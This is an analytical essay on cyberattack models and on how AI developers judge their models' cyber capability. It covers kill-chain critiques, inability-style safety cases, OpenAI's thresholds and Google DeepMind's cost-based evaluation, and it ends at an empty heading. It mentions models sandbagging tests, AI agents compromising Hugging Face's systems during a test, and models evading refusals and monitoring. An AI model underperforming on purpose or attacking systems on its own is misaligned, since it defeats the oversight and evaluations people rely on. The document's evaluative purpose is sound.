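Eight months after the Senate report, Engel argued in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (2014) that too much attention to the model could make a company less secure. Engel, who had founded a security company, thought the model encouraged defenders to concentrate on keeping malicious software out of the network. In Engel's view, a determined attacker would always get in, and perimeter defences would then be no help.

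Engel objected to particular stages. Exploitation occurs only if the attacker exploits a flaw, and installation only if the attacker uses malicious software. A disloyal employee, or someone who logs in remotely with a stolen password, may need to do neither. Similarly, anyone with a valid login may be able to reach a company's cloud data without delivering or installing anything. Engel also complained that the first six stages all deal with getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh covers everything the attacker does afterwards, which can take months and "thousands of small steps".

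The Target breach supports about half of this argument. The thieves entered with a contractor's login, and the part of the attack that nobody could explain took place inside the network. But they used malicious software once inside, and Target's security products detected it. The security team failed to act on the detection, and a different diagram would not necessarily have changed that. Engel recommended software that detects unusual behaviour inside a network. His company, LightCyber, worked in that field, so he had a commercial interest in the argument, but others without one made similar points.

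He also wrote that defenders cannot directly address or influence the first three stages, because attackers research their targets and prepare their tools out of sight. This is slightly overstated, since the Senate staff found things that Target and Fazio could have done at all three stages, such as training employees to recognise suspicious emails. But a company cannot observe attackers writing malicious software on their own computers.

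Malone (2016), in *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes Patrick Reidy, who had spoken about insider threats at the FBI, as saying that the kill chain model was excellent for external attacks but did not really work for insiders. Malone, whose job was to simulate attacks on companies, told a conference in Las Vegas that "every attacker will become an insider if they are persistent enough" (Computerworld, 2016). If both are right, the model also works poorly for the later and longer part of most serious intrusions.

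### Attackers who change course

Other objections concern the order of the stages. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, faulted the 2011 model for leaving out the intelligence that intruders gather once inside and their subsequent "fluid movement between steps." An intruder who learns something new about the network may go back to an earlier stage or start on a different target. A Microsoft explainer also notes that attackers do not always follow every stage.

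John Lambert, a security specialist at Microsoft, described the underlying problem more exactly in a 2015 essay that does not mention kill chains. *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* contrasts the lists of computers that companies keep with the network of connections, or graph, that intruders follow from one computer to another.

Lambert's example starts with a server that hundreds of people use. An intruder who controls it can take over the accounts of two of those users, each of whom administers a different machine. On each machine, the intruder can then take over the account of someone who administers the company's most valuable system. Securing only one of the two machines therefore leaves a route to that system through the other.

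A point in a graph is necessary only if every route to the goal passes through it. In Lambert's example, the shared server is necessary only for an intruder who starts there. One who first breaks into another computer may never need it. Neither of the two machines in the middle is necessary, wherever the intruder starts, because each is on only one of the two routes. A kill chain would accurately describe the whole episode as movement inside the network on the way to the final stage, but it would leave out the choice of routes that makes each middle machine dispensable.

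Lambert thought defenders had some advantages. Companies create the connections themselves when they set up accounts and permissions, and they can learn everything about their own networks, while an intruder has to explore piece by piece. They can therefore remove connections and create points that every route must pass through. As a result, the same step may be a bottleneck at one company and avoidable at another, depending partly on how well each has arranged its defences.

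### What the model was for

Supporters of the kill chain answered that critics were judging it against the wrong purpose. Mason (2014), in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*, replied to Engel within two weeks that some of the most successful security teams used it. Mason had learned about it from large US defence contractors, which repeatedly faced the same intruders. Breaking Defense (2018) describes Lockheed Martin's aim as a feedback loop, in which traces from one attempt help defenders catch the next. On this view, defenders can use the chain without believing that every attack has exactly seven steps.

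The 2011 paper's case study shows how this worked. On 3 March 2009, Hutchins and colleagues found a malicious attachment in an email to five people. A second attempt came the next day. The third, on 23 March, looked quite different and exploited a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders had known about. But the intruders had packaged the malicious code the same way, with the same hidden program to control the victim's computer and an internet address they had used before. The defenders recognised these and blocked the email, ten days before the software's maker publicly acknowledged the flaw.

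The defenders also learned about stages they could not watch. The first two attachments contained harmless copies of documents from a professional institute's website, which showed where the intruders had looked for material. Engel was right that defenders do not see the early stages as they happen, but they can sometimes reconstruct those stages afterwards and use what they learn against the next intrusion.

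This is a good reply on behalf of a company that faces persistent intruders, but it helps less against attackers who come once or who change everything between attempts. It also weakens what supporters can claim about the stages. The CyberWire, a security news publisher, praises the model for putting defences "where we know the enemy must travel", but in March 2009 Hutchins and colleagues knew only where one group *usually* travelled. A defence based on an opponent's habits can work very well even though the opponent is free to change them. These intruders could have replaced the hidden program and the internet address, as they had already replaced the flaw, but doing so would have taken time and money.

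### Longer and looser chains

Malone kept the original chain, relabelled it the "perimeter breach" chain, and added two more after it. In the second, the internal kill chain, the intruder explores the network, gains wider permissions and moves towards the systems that matter. In the third, the intruder studies a particular system and manipulates it, for example to redirect a company's bank transfers. Malone regarded the internal chain as common to most objectives and the third as dependent on what the intruder wants.

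This fixes the seventh stage, which covered too much. The Senate staff could have used it to properly classify the thieves' unexplained movement through Target's network. It also handles insiders more naturally, because they can start at the second chain. But the stages still follow one another in a line. Malone showed a spiral and a tree as alternatives, which would represent repetition and choice better but are harder to turn into a list of defences.

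In his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Paul Pols combined the kill chain with ATT&CK to produce the Unified Kill Chain, which he designed for comparing attacks as well as defending against them. (Fancy Bear is a Russian hacking group.) The version that Microsoft describes has 18 stages. Attackers may skip stages or return to earlier ones, so the model can describe an intrusion that repeats a stage, which the original kill chain can do only by starting again.

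Making stages optional adds flexibility, but blocking one stage may then not stop the attack, and a defender has to know which stages the attacker will use. There is also no agreed list of stages. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* cites Pols for the many variants in the literature, some of which have different types of stages. Two analysts who study the same intrusion may therefore divide it differently, and a statement that a tool fails at "stage five" is unclear unless the reader knows which variant is meant.

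Hutchins, the lead author of the 2011 paper, has since accepted part of this criticism. He later joined Meta, and *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes a chain of ten links for threats ranging from espionage to scams. It uses one model for all of these because real operations mix them, and a framework built only for hacking might miss the disinformation that accompanies it. The chain also starts before reconnaissance, since someone who researches a target on social media probably needs an account first. SecurityWeek points out that independent researchers and police are more likely than a company's own security team to see these early phases.

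Nimmo and Hutchins describe the links in their 2023 model as modular and write that "not every operator goes through every phase". In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues had claimed that one mitigation breaks the chain. The 2023 paper's summary is more careful, saying that breaking a single link can disrupt "at least part of the operation" and breaking many can disrupt all of it. Elsewhere, the paper still says that disrupting one tactic can disrupt an entire operation. The newer position is much closer to how investigators use such models in practice, though it is not quite a retraction, because the newer model covers many more kinds of activity.

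### Stages that take less time

Most of these criticisms date from before capable AI agents, and Hutchins and colleagues assumed in the original model that a person carried out the attack. They wrote that the intruders they studied needed manual control, with "hands on the keyboard", once inside a network. Lockheed Martin's *Intelligence Driven Defense* still treats both attack and defence as human work: "Events caused by a human must be resolved by a human." When an AI agent carries out the attack, the stages may remain, but the pauses between them can shrink or disappear.

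In his slides, Malone estimated how long a sophisticated attacker would need for each stage after getting past the perimeter.

| Chain | Stage | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal reconnaissance | 1 to 2 weeks or more |
| Internal | Internal exploitation | 2 days |
| Internal | Enterprise privilege escalation | 1 to 3 days |
| Internal | Lateral movement | 4 hours |
| Target manipulation | Target reconnaissance | 1 week to 3 months |
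| Target manipulation | Target exploitation | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Weaponization | 1 week to 3 months |
| Target manipulation | Installation | 1 hour |
| Target manipulation | Execution | 1 second |

If the stages happen one after another, their shortest times add up to about 24 days. Two periods of research and one of preparation account for 21 of those days. If an AI system made those three stages ten times faster without speeding up the others, they would take about two days, and the whole sequence would take a little over five.

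Malone thought defenders succeed when they can find and remove an intruder in less time than the intruder needs to reach the objective. A company that takes two weeks to do this would have stopped even the quickest attacker in his table. It would be more than a week too late against the attacker sped up by AI, even though the AI system did nothing the attacker could not already do. A test that checks only whether a model makes an impossible stage possible would have missed this speedup. Defenders can also use AI to work faster, so the outcome depends on which side gains more speed.

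AI may also make new tools so easy to produce that a group could replace all of them between attempts. If the attackers of March 2009 had done this, the defenders would have had far less to recognise. Such replacement would weaken the best argument for the kill chain as a defensive tool, even if the stages stayed the same.

### Which objections affect a threshold

A security team can tolerate a model that is often wrong about individual attacks. Suppose 60 of every 100 intrusions involve malicious software and the other 40 rely on stolen passwords. A defence that blocked all malicious software would stop up to 60 of them, an excellent result for most companies, even though some attackers would skip the stage it protects. The team could then work on passwords.

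An AI model that is useless at producing malicious software may still help someone carry out an intrusion, because attackers can skip that stage, as the same 40 intrusions show. When they do, a security team using the kill chain as a checklist loses only part of its benefit. But a developer that judged its model safe because the model couldn't produce malicious software no longer has a reason to think so. The objections about optional stages and multiple routes are therefore much more serious for a threshold than for a checklist, at least where the threshold depends on every attacker having to pass through one stage.

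The developer could respond by defining the stage more broadly. An intruder can do without malicious software, but an outsider always has to get access somehow, so "gaining access" is a necessary stage. It is also much harder to test, because to show that a model cannot help with it, the developer would have to consider stolen passwords, deceived employees, weak contractors and routes that nobody has yet tried. The expanded chains have narrower stages, which are easier to test because a tester can tell whether a model has completed one, but attackers are more likely to have a way around each of them.

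Some objections are easier for an AI developer to address than for the company under attack. If the developer's tests concentrate on malicious software and the perimeter, it can add tests for what happens after a login with a stolen password. It can also split up the seventh stage, which covers months of varied work, because a single test of the whole stage would reveal little about which part is hard. Although a retailer cannot watch strangers prepare an attack, a developer can test directly whether its model would help them prepare.

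The Target breach shows that attackers may not have to carry out a difficult step themselves, a problem the practitioners' criticisms barely address. The thieves could buy most of their main tool for about $2,000 instead of writing it from scratch, so a model's inability to write such a program would not have protected anyone. A developer that relies on a step being difficult therefore needs to know whether attackers can pay someone else to do it or steal the result, as the thieves stole Fazio's login.

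The evidence about where attackers get stuck also has a gap in the early stages. If 90 groups out of 100 give up while preparing an attack, the intended victims see only the other ten. Even if those ten get through the later stages fairly often, an analyst who studies the victims' records could easily conclude that the hard part comes after entry, although most groups never got that far.

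## The cyber inability argument: what failure at one step can show

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it is too weak at cyberattacks to help anyone carry one out. In 2024, most developers relied on some version of this argument, often without spelling it out. That year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which set out what the argument would have to contain. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

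A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and rail use them. Goemans and colleagues wrote theirs as an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument holds that the safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause it but reliably won't. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood of the three, and they offered their safety case template as a proof of concept.

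### From the top claim to a test score

The template starts with a claim too broad to test and replaces it with narrower ones. Some steps divide a claim into parts (decomposition), and others swap it for a similar claim that is easier to check (substitution). Each step assumes either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the substitute is fair. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

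One branch of the argument runs like this:

1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model does not make conventional cyberattacks more dangerous. (A separate branch deals with new kinds of attack.)
3. The model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.
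4. The model falls short on two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. The tasks and their pass marks are good indicators of ability in a real attack.
6. The testers ran the tasks in suitable settings, for example with the model working alone or with a person helping it.
7. In a given setting, the model did not score above the apprentice's level, and a second reviewer checked the result.
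8. The testers drew out the model's full ability.

A proxy task is an exercise that testers can safely run and grade in place of a real attack step. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must find hidden text in a target system. The non-expert might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks.

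The seventh claim is worded slightly too leniently. A model that exactly matched the apprentice would pass, although raising a non-expert to that level is uplift under the template. The tiers also leave out a kind of help that may matter more. A model that let non-experts attack ten times as often without making them more skilled would provide no uplift by this definition. Goemans and colleagues recognised this and called for a way to account for larger and more frequent attacks.

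### The asymmetry

The fourth claim depends on the assumption that failure on *either* set of tasks is enough to dismiss the danger in the third. In an attack tree, finding a flaw and exploiting it are the two children of an AND node.

The logic is sound for any step that an attack requires. The attack cannot succeed unless the step does, so

P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(step succeeds).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. If a non-expert using the model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, however good the model is at everything else. Success at one step does not guarantee any minimum chance for the whole attack. Even if the model made finding a flaw certain, the attack's chance of succeeding could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on the other steps.

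When several paths lead to the same harm, a developer has to find a step that the model fails on each path to rule out the harm, while showing that the model is dangerous takes only one path on which it succeeds at every step. A few tests that are easy to run may therefore be enough to rule out the harm for a weak model. If a model passes them, the developer can no longer use them to argue that it is safe, but passing doesn't show that the model can carry out an attack.

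Even a valid ceiling does not rule out uplift. Suppose a non-expert without AI has a 1% chance of finding a flaw and a 10% chance of exploiting it, so a 0.1% chance of doing both. A model that gives no help with the first step but makes the second certain raises the total to 1%. If 1,000 people try, the expected number of successes rises from one to ten. A model's failure at a required step blocks an attack path only if attackers have almost no chance of completing that step without the model.

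The step also has to be required, and finding a flaw often isn't, because attackers can use one that has already been published. A model that failed the discovery tasks but passed the exploitation tasks could help them, yet the "either" rule would clear it. Goemans and colleagues at one point describe the danger as "discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities", and under that wording a model would have to fail both sets of tasks to be cleared.

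### Covering every path

Nobody can test a model on every possible attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" cases, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, on the grounds that a model that cannot help with these probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. A model with uneven abilities could fail a beginner's task and still be useful to an expert. Under the template, developers should justify their choice of cases with outside experts and consult governments, which may know of secret attack methods.

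New kinds of attack are harder still, because testers cannot write a task for an attack nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. This part is no longer an inability argument, since it allows that the model may be capable of such attacks. Goemans and colleagues note that the harm could come faster than the response, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download.

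The template also left out attacks without a human attacker. Every danger in it consists of an attacker, a method and a target, and in 2024 AI systems attacking on their own still seemed speculative. By September 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A safety case that considered only what a model could do for human attackers would have missed this path, however carefully the developer had tested the others.

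### Full effort and fair tasks

A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough. Under the template, testers should therefore give the model tools, improve its instructions and train it on worked examples until further effort brings little gain. They should try harder when the attacker in question is more capable. A government may still have private training data that the testers lack, and attackers may not reveal their own improvements. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks to leave a margin for this, but don't say how large the margin should be.

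A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of it and expected extra training to expose it. Anthropic has since checked a random sample of 1,000 records from its tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging, according to its account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz objects that this works only while models that hide their abilities mention it in their visible reasoning, and he doubts that this will last.

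The proxy tasks must be no harder than the real step. An easier task makes an inability argument more convincing, because a model that fails a simplified version would probably fail the real step too. Failing a task that is harder than the real step shows very little. Developers under pressure to release a model have a reason to choose hard tasks, and Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to check the selection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes overly hard proxy tasks in a checklist of possible faults, and gives the example of a team that notices its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

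Average scores can also mislead, because a model that solves only 20 tasks out of 100 might solve every task of one type, and some attackers may need only that type. The pass marks depend on knowing how well real non-experts and apprentices would do, but volunteers in an experiment don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of such reliable data makes an inability argument less credible.

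### Help from elsewhere

The template has no separate claim that attackers cannot get the missing step from another source. It defines the non-expert as someone who already has commercial AI models and basic AI tools, but suggests measuring unaided performance with people who have only internet search.

Suppose one developer's model can find flaws but not exploit them, and a rival's model can only exploit flaws it is given. Each developer could clear its own model because it fails one of the two sets of tasks, but an attacker with both models could complete the attack. A person can also fill the gap, as when criminals sold the Target thieves their main tool. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, its June 2026 announcement of a new model, OpenAI concedes that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

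To address this, a developer would have to test its model together with the other help attackers can get. The result could change whenever a competitor releases something new, even if the developer's model stays the same.

### Confidence in the whole argument

All these conditions have to hold at once, so a safety case is itself a large AND node. Barrett and colleagues worked out what this means for a small part of the template with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component:

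0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 50 components at the same level, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer could do better by supporting a claim in several different ways, so that the argument still holds if one fails.

They also estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold, using 50 simulated experts, all copies of one small OpenAI model. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The results barely changed when they repeated the exercise, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of the same model are likely to share the same mistakes. The estimates also apply to the template before a developer has tried to fix its weaknesses.

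### Safety cases without risk models

SaferAI's *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) raises a more basic objection, that safety cases cannot replace risk models. A risk model traces the events that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A safety case collects the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument that the system is safe, so it doesn't have to cover every way things could go wrong.

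They add that substitution makes safety cases represent risk poorly, because an easier claim replaces the real event. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive case for safety can hide failures that nobody has examined. Leveson thought such documents would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was *unsafe*.

Goemans and colleagues started from what they called risk models, but each model includes only an attacker, a method and a target. It leaves out the events between the exploited flaw and the damage to, say, a power supply. Without those events, a reader cannot check whether an attacker could get around the tested step, and the inability argument depends on that step being required.

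The criticism is therefore sound, though explicit risk models would not solve everything. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that any risk estimate built from many parts also requires great confidence in each part. Two of them, Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie, had helped produce the 99.3% figure. The group recommends using risk models as evidence within a safety case. For an inability argument, this would mean mapping the paths before choosing which steps to test.

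### Inability arguments in 2026

By 2026, leading models could pass some of the tests that the template relied on. Goemans and colleagues had suggested drawing tasks from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each task. The post quotes Anthropic as saying it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in cyber capabilities, and notes that Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk. A developer whose model passes these tests cannot use the 2024 argument, which depends on the model failing them.

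OpenAI continued to use an inability argument, but for a narrower claim. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having High cyber capability, the second-highest level in its policy. From then on, it claimed only that its leading models had not reached the highest level, Critical, and no longer that they were safe without special safeguards. A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

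OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) makes this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests lasting several days, the model looked for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. It found promising ones and built parts of attacks, but never a complete, working one. OpenAI identified the main bottleneck as judging which leads to pursue and how to turn them into something usable. It then extended the conclusion to two smaller models because they had scored lower on proxy tasks.

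*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside company Irregular, describes similar limits, with clear weaknesses against well-protected targets and in coordinating an operation. The model solved 19 of Irregular's 197 challenges involving unknown flaws in current products, and none of the nine hardest. These results are good evidence that the model fell short of Critical, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled person could do with it, because that person might supply the missing judgment. OpenAI's definition of Critical largely avoids that question because it concerns what a model can do without human help.

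OpenAI could not make this argument for long with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, after the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's policy, so the company has no further cyber threshold to rule out, and its case for releasing Astra now depends on control and trustworthiness.

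Some researchers expect the same change outside cybersecurity. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a draft safety case for AI systems that might pursue harmful goals of their own. One part is an argument that the system lacks the stealth to cause unacceptable harm, and the researchers expect to remove that part from any future version.

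OpenAI still relies on the idea that an attacker has to complete every step. The GPT-5.6 system card describes severe harm as requiring a chain of successful steps and says that OpenAI has placed safeguards all along it. OpenAI now uses the chain to support a claim about its safeguards instead of the model's weakness, but attackers can still retry or look for another route. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions. If an attacker made ten such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be about 59%. If one did, the other safeguards would have to stop the attack.

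## Google DeepMind's stage-by-stage test of cyberattack capability

An attacker who retries or looks for another route pays for each attempt in time, skill and money. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have proposed judging a model by how far it lowers those costs. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out a method with four stages:

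1. Choose a set of attack chains that represents real attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each chain.
3. Test the model on tasks that reflect those bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of how far the model lowers attackers' costs.

The paper is mainly for defenders, who want to know which parts of an attack AI will make easier so they can spend their budgets there. Google has since used the method to help judge whether its models have reached the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. That use depends much more on the fourth stage, where the results have to be combined into an overall conclusion.

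### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is that it could make attacks much cheaper. Some stages of an attack have been so slow, or have required so much expertise, that only well-funded groups could manage them. For example, an expert can take months to find a previously unknown software flaw. If a model did much of that work, well-funded groups could attack more often, and poorer groups could carry out attacks they couldn't afford before.

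Measuring costs would also capture speedups like the one in the example based on Malone's estimates, where AI let an intruder work much faster without doing anything new.

To track such changes, the researchers borrowed an idea from how inflation is measured. Statisticians choose a basket of goods that households typically buy and price it repeatedly. The "basket of cyber goods" contains typical attacks, and the analyst estimates how much cheaper a new model makes each one.

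A price index with a fixed basket misstates what shoppers end up paying because they switch to whatever has become cheaper, and a fixed basket of attacks has the same weakness. Suppose the basket contains two attacks that cost $100,000 each, and a model halves the cost of one. The basket's total cost falls by 25%, from $200,000 to $150,000, but an attacker who would be happy with either attack now pays 50% less. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating the basket as attackers adapt, but incident data will show a switch only after attackers have made it.

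### Choosing the attacks

For the first stage, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used detailed reconstructions of breaches from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and a database of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. They chose seven types of attack, favouring those that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to become easier with AI. SaferAI later used this list in its own risk models.

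| Attack type | What it involves | One of the examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Deceiving people with false messages | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) |
| Malware | Malicious software, including ransomware | WannaCry (2017) |
| Denial of service | Overloading a service so that nobody can use it | Dyn (2016) |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepting communication between two parties | Superfish (2015) |
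| SQL injection | Abusing a website's access to its database | Heartland Payment Systems (2008) |
| Zero-day attack | Using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Stuxnet (2010) |
| Cross-site scripting | Inserting malicious code into a web page | Roundcube webmail (2024) |

Much of this evidence comes from real attackers. One source was Google's record of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, its family of AI models. Some uses were mundane, such as writing fake company profiles or thinking up ideas for a publicity campaign. Records like these help in choosing tests because they show what attackers wanted from a model, but they are poor evidence of whether the model's answers helped.

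The researchers chose attacks partly because AI was likely to help with them, so a total for the basket would not be an average for cyberattacks as a whole. A price index made up of goods expected to get cheaper would similarly exaggerate the general fall in prices. The selection still makes sense for a warning system.

The seven types also overlap. One phishing example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, but ransomware also counts as malware. Adding up the savings across all seven types could therefore count the same saving twice.

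### Which stages cost the most

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues first went through Mandiant's reconstructions and listed the main difficulties an attacker faces in six of the seven attack types, all but cross-site scripting. They then surveyed ten Google specialists in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weak points.

The survey covered 13 attacks since 2010 that had done, or could have done, exceptional damage. They included the Target breach, Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020. Each specialist took two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses, such as equipment, needed to repeat each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages. The estimates assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The specialists gave ranges and also estimated the least that a sophisticated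 attacker might need.

Seven of the attacks had two assessors, who compared their reasoning and could revise their estimates. The other six had one assessor, who received anonymous comments from a colleague. The researchers then valued labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
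|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be averages over all 13 attacks. They cannot be averages over only the attacks where a stage was a bottleneck, because four of the shares are below 10%.

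The 10% threshold is low. If the cost of an attack were spread evenly over seven stages, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The survey found 34 bottlenecks in the 13 attacks, or between two and three per attack. These stages are expensive, but they don't necessarily stop most attackers. The estimates assume the attacker is a Google professional who can complete every stage given enough time, while a beginner might find even a low-cost stage impossible. They are therefore a better guide to how much a model would speed up competent attackers than to how many new attackers it would create.

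Repeating an attack may also cost more for a Google employee than it did for the criminals. Assuming 250 working days in a year, one day of the imaginary expert's time is worth $2,000, about what the Target thieves would have paid for most of their main tool. A single attack can also dominate an average, as SolarWinds did in the final stage, where the average cost was $525,000 with it and $16,500 without it.

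Consistent underestimation, though, distorts cost estimates much less than it distorts the probabilities in the DHS bioterrorism assessment, because costs are added and probabilities are multiplied. If experts put the cost of every stage at half its true value, the total will also be half its true value, and each stage's share will be exactly right. All ten specialists worked for one company and may well have shared assumptions, but a general tendency to guess low would change the shares little.

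### Gemini 2.0 Flash's results

For the third stage, the researchers used 50 capture-the-flag exercises from Pattern Labs, a security testing company. The exercises were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service, while others required it to avoid detection or pursue a larger goal across a simulated network. The model had 30 turns per exercise and could issue one command per turn.

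The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results show only what that model could do in early 2025. It solved 11 of the 50 exercises: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

Google DeepMind also reported the share of exercises the model solved in each of four skills: 40% in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in vulnerability exploitation. The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are. If each exercise tests only one skill, the only whole numbers that fit are 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. One more success in reconnaissance would have doubled the rate for that skill.

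The gap between 40% and 6% may also partly reflect the format of the exercises, which may have made one group easier than another. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at staying hidden because those exercises depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In other exercises, it often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of approaches that had already failed.

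The researchers concluded that other tests neglect three stages where AI has significant potential: reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a network. Their results support the claim of AI's potential for evasion. The model failed most of the reconnaissance exercises, so the evidence for that stage comes more from records of attackers using AI for research.

### The missing cost score

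In the fourth stage, Rodriguez and colleagues aimed to give the model a "cost differential score", which would be higher the more the model could lower attackers' costs, but they did not publish one. They reported the solve rates and a heatmap that shades each type and stage of attack by the potential reduction in cost. The heatmap has no numbers and no row for cross-site scripting, and they gave no rule for converting solve rates into costs. They had proposed measuring how long a model takes, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat a task on many targets, but they reported only how often it succeeded.

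A model's solve rate is not enough to calculate how much it would save an attacker. Weaponization accounts for about 36% of the cost of an average attack in the survey. If a model did 30% of that work, the whole attack would be about 11% cheaper. If the attacker had to check and redo everything the model produced, the saving might be zero. Even if a model made weaponization free, 64% of the cost would remain, so an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 16 attacks instead of 10.

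Some necessary data were also missing. For instance, none of the 13 attacks in the survey was primarily a denial-of-service attack, so the survey provides no cost shares for that part of the basket.

The researchers therefore reached their overall conclusion by judgment. They wrote that the model "currently lacks the offensive cybersecurity capabilities to enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors", and that leading models mainly added speed and scale. The first claim is reasonable for a model that solved one hard exercise out of 12. The second is plausible, but the exercises did not test it, since the researchers didn't report how long the model took or how long a person would have needed.

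A company that wants to know where to strengthen its network needs to find the darkest cells in the grid, and it would learn little more from a total score. But a developer using a single threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it, even when the model scores 40% on one skill and 6% on another.

### Google's threshold and its early warning

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains one threshold for cyberattacks, called "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

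Although Google calls this a Critical Capability Level, the wording is close to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. It refers to expected harm and does not name any task that the model must be able to do. It also gives no figure for sufficient uplift or severe harm, so nobody can tell from a test score alone whether a model has reached the level. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its definitions the previous September to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures.

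Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the main one, to catch models that might otherwise reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. It calls the tests for this "early warning evaluations". When a model sets off the alert, experts assess how close it is to the main threshold, and Google draws up a response plan, which usually includes more safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was set too low, but it makes the alert less useful to outsiders unless Google publishes each change and the reasons for it.

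If a model reaches the main threshold, Google requires a safety case showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before a general release. When deciding whether to release the model, Google may also consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less well guarded. This differs from the test for reaching the threshold, which compares the model with a world without generative AI.

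### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 out of 12, then 0 out of 13

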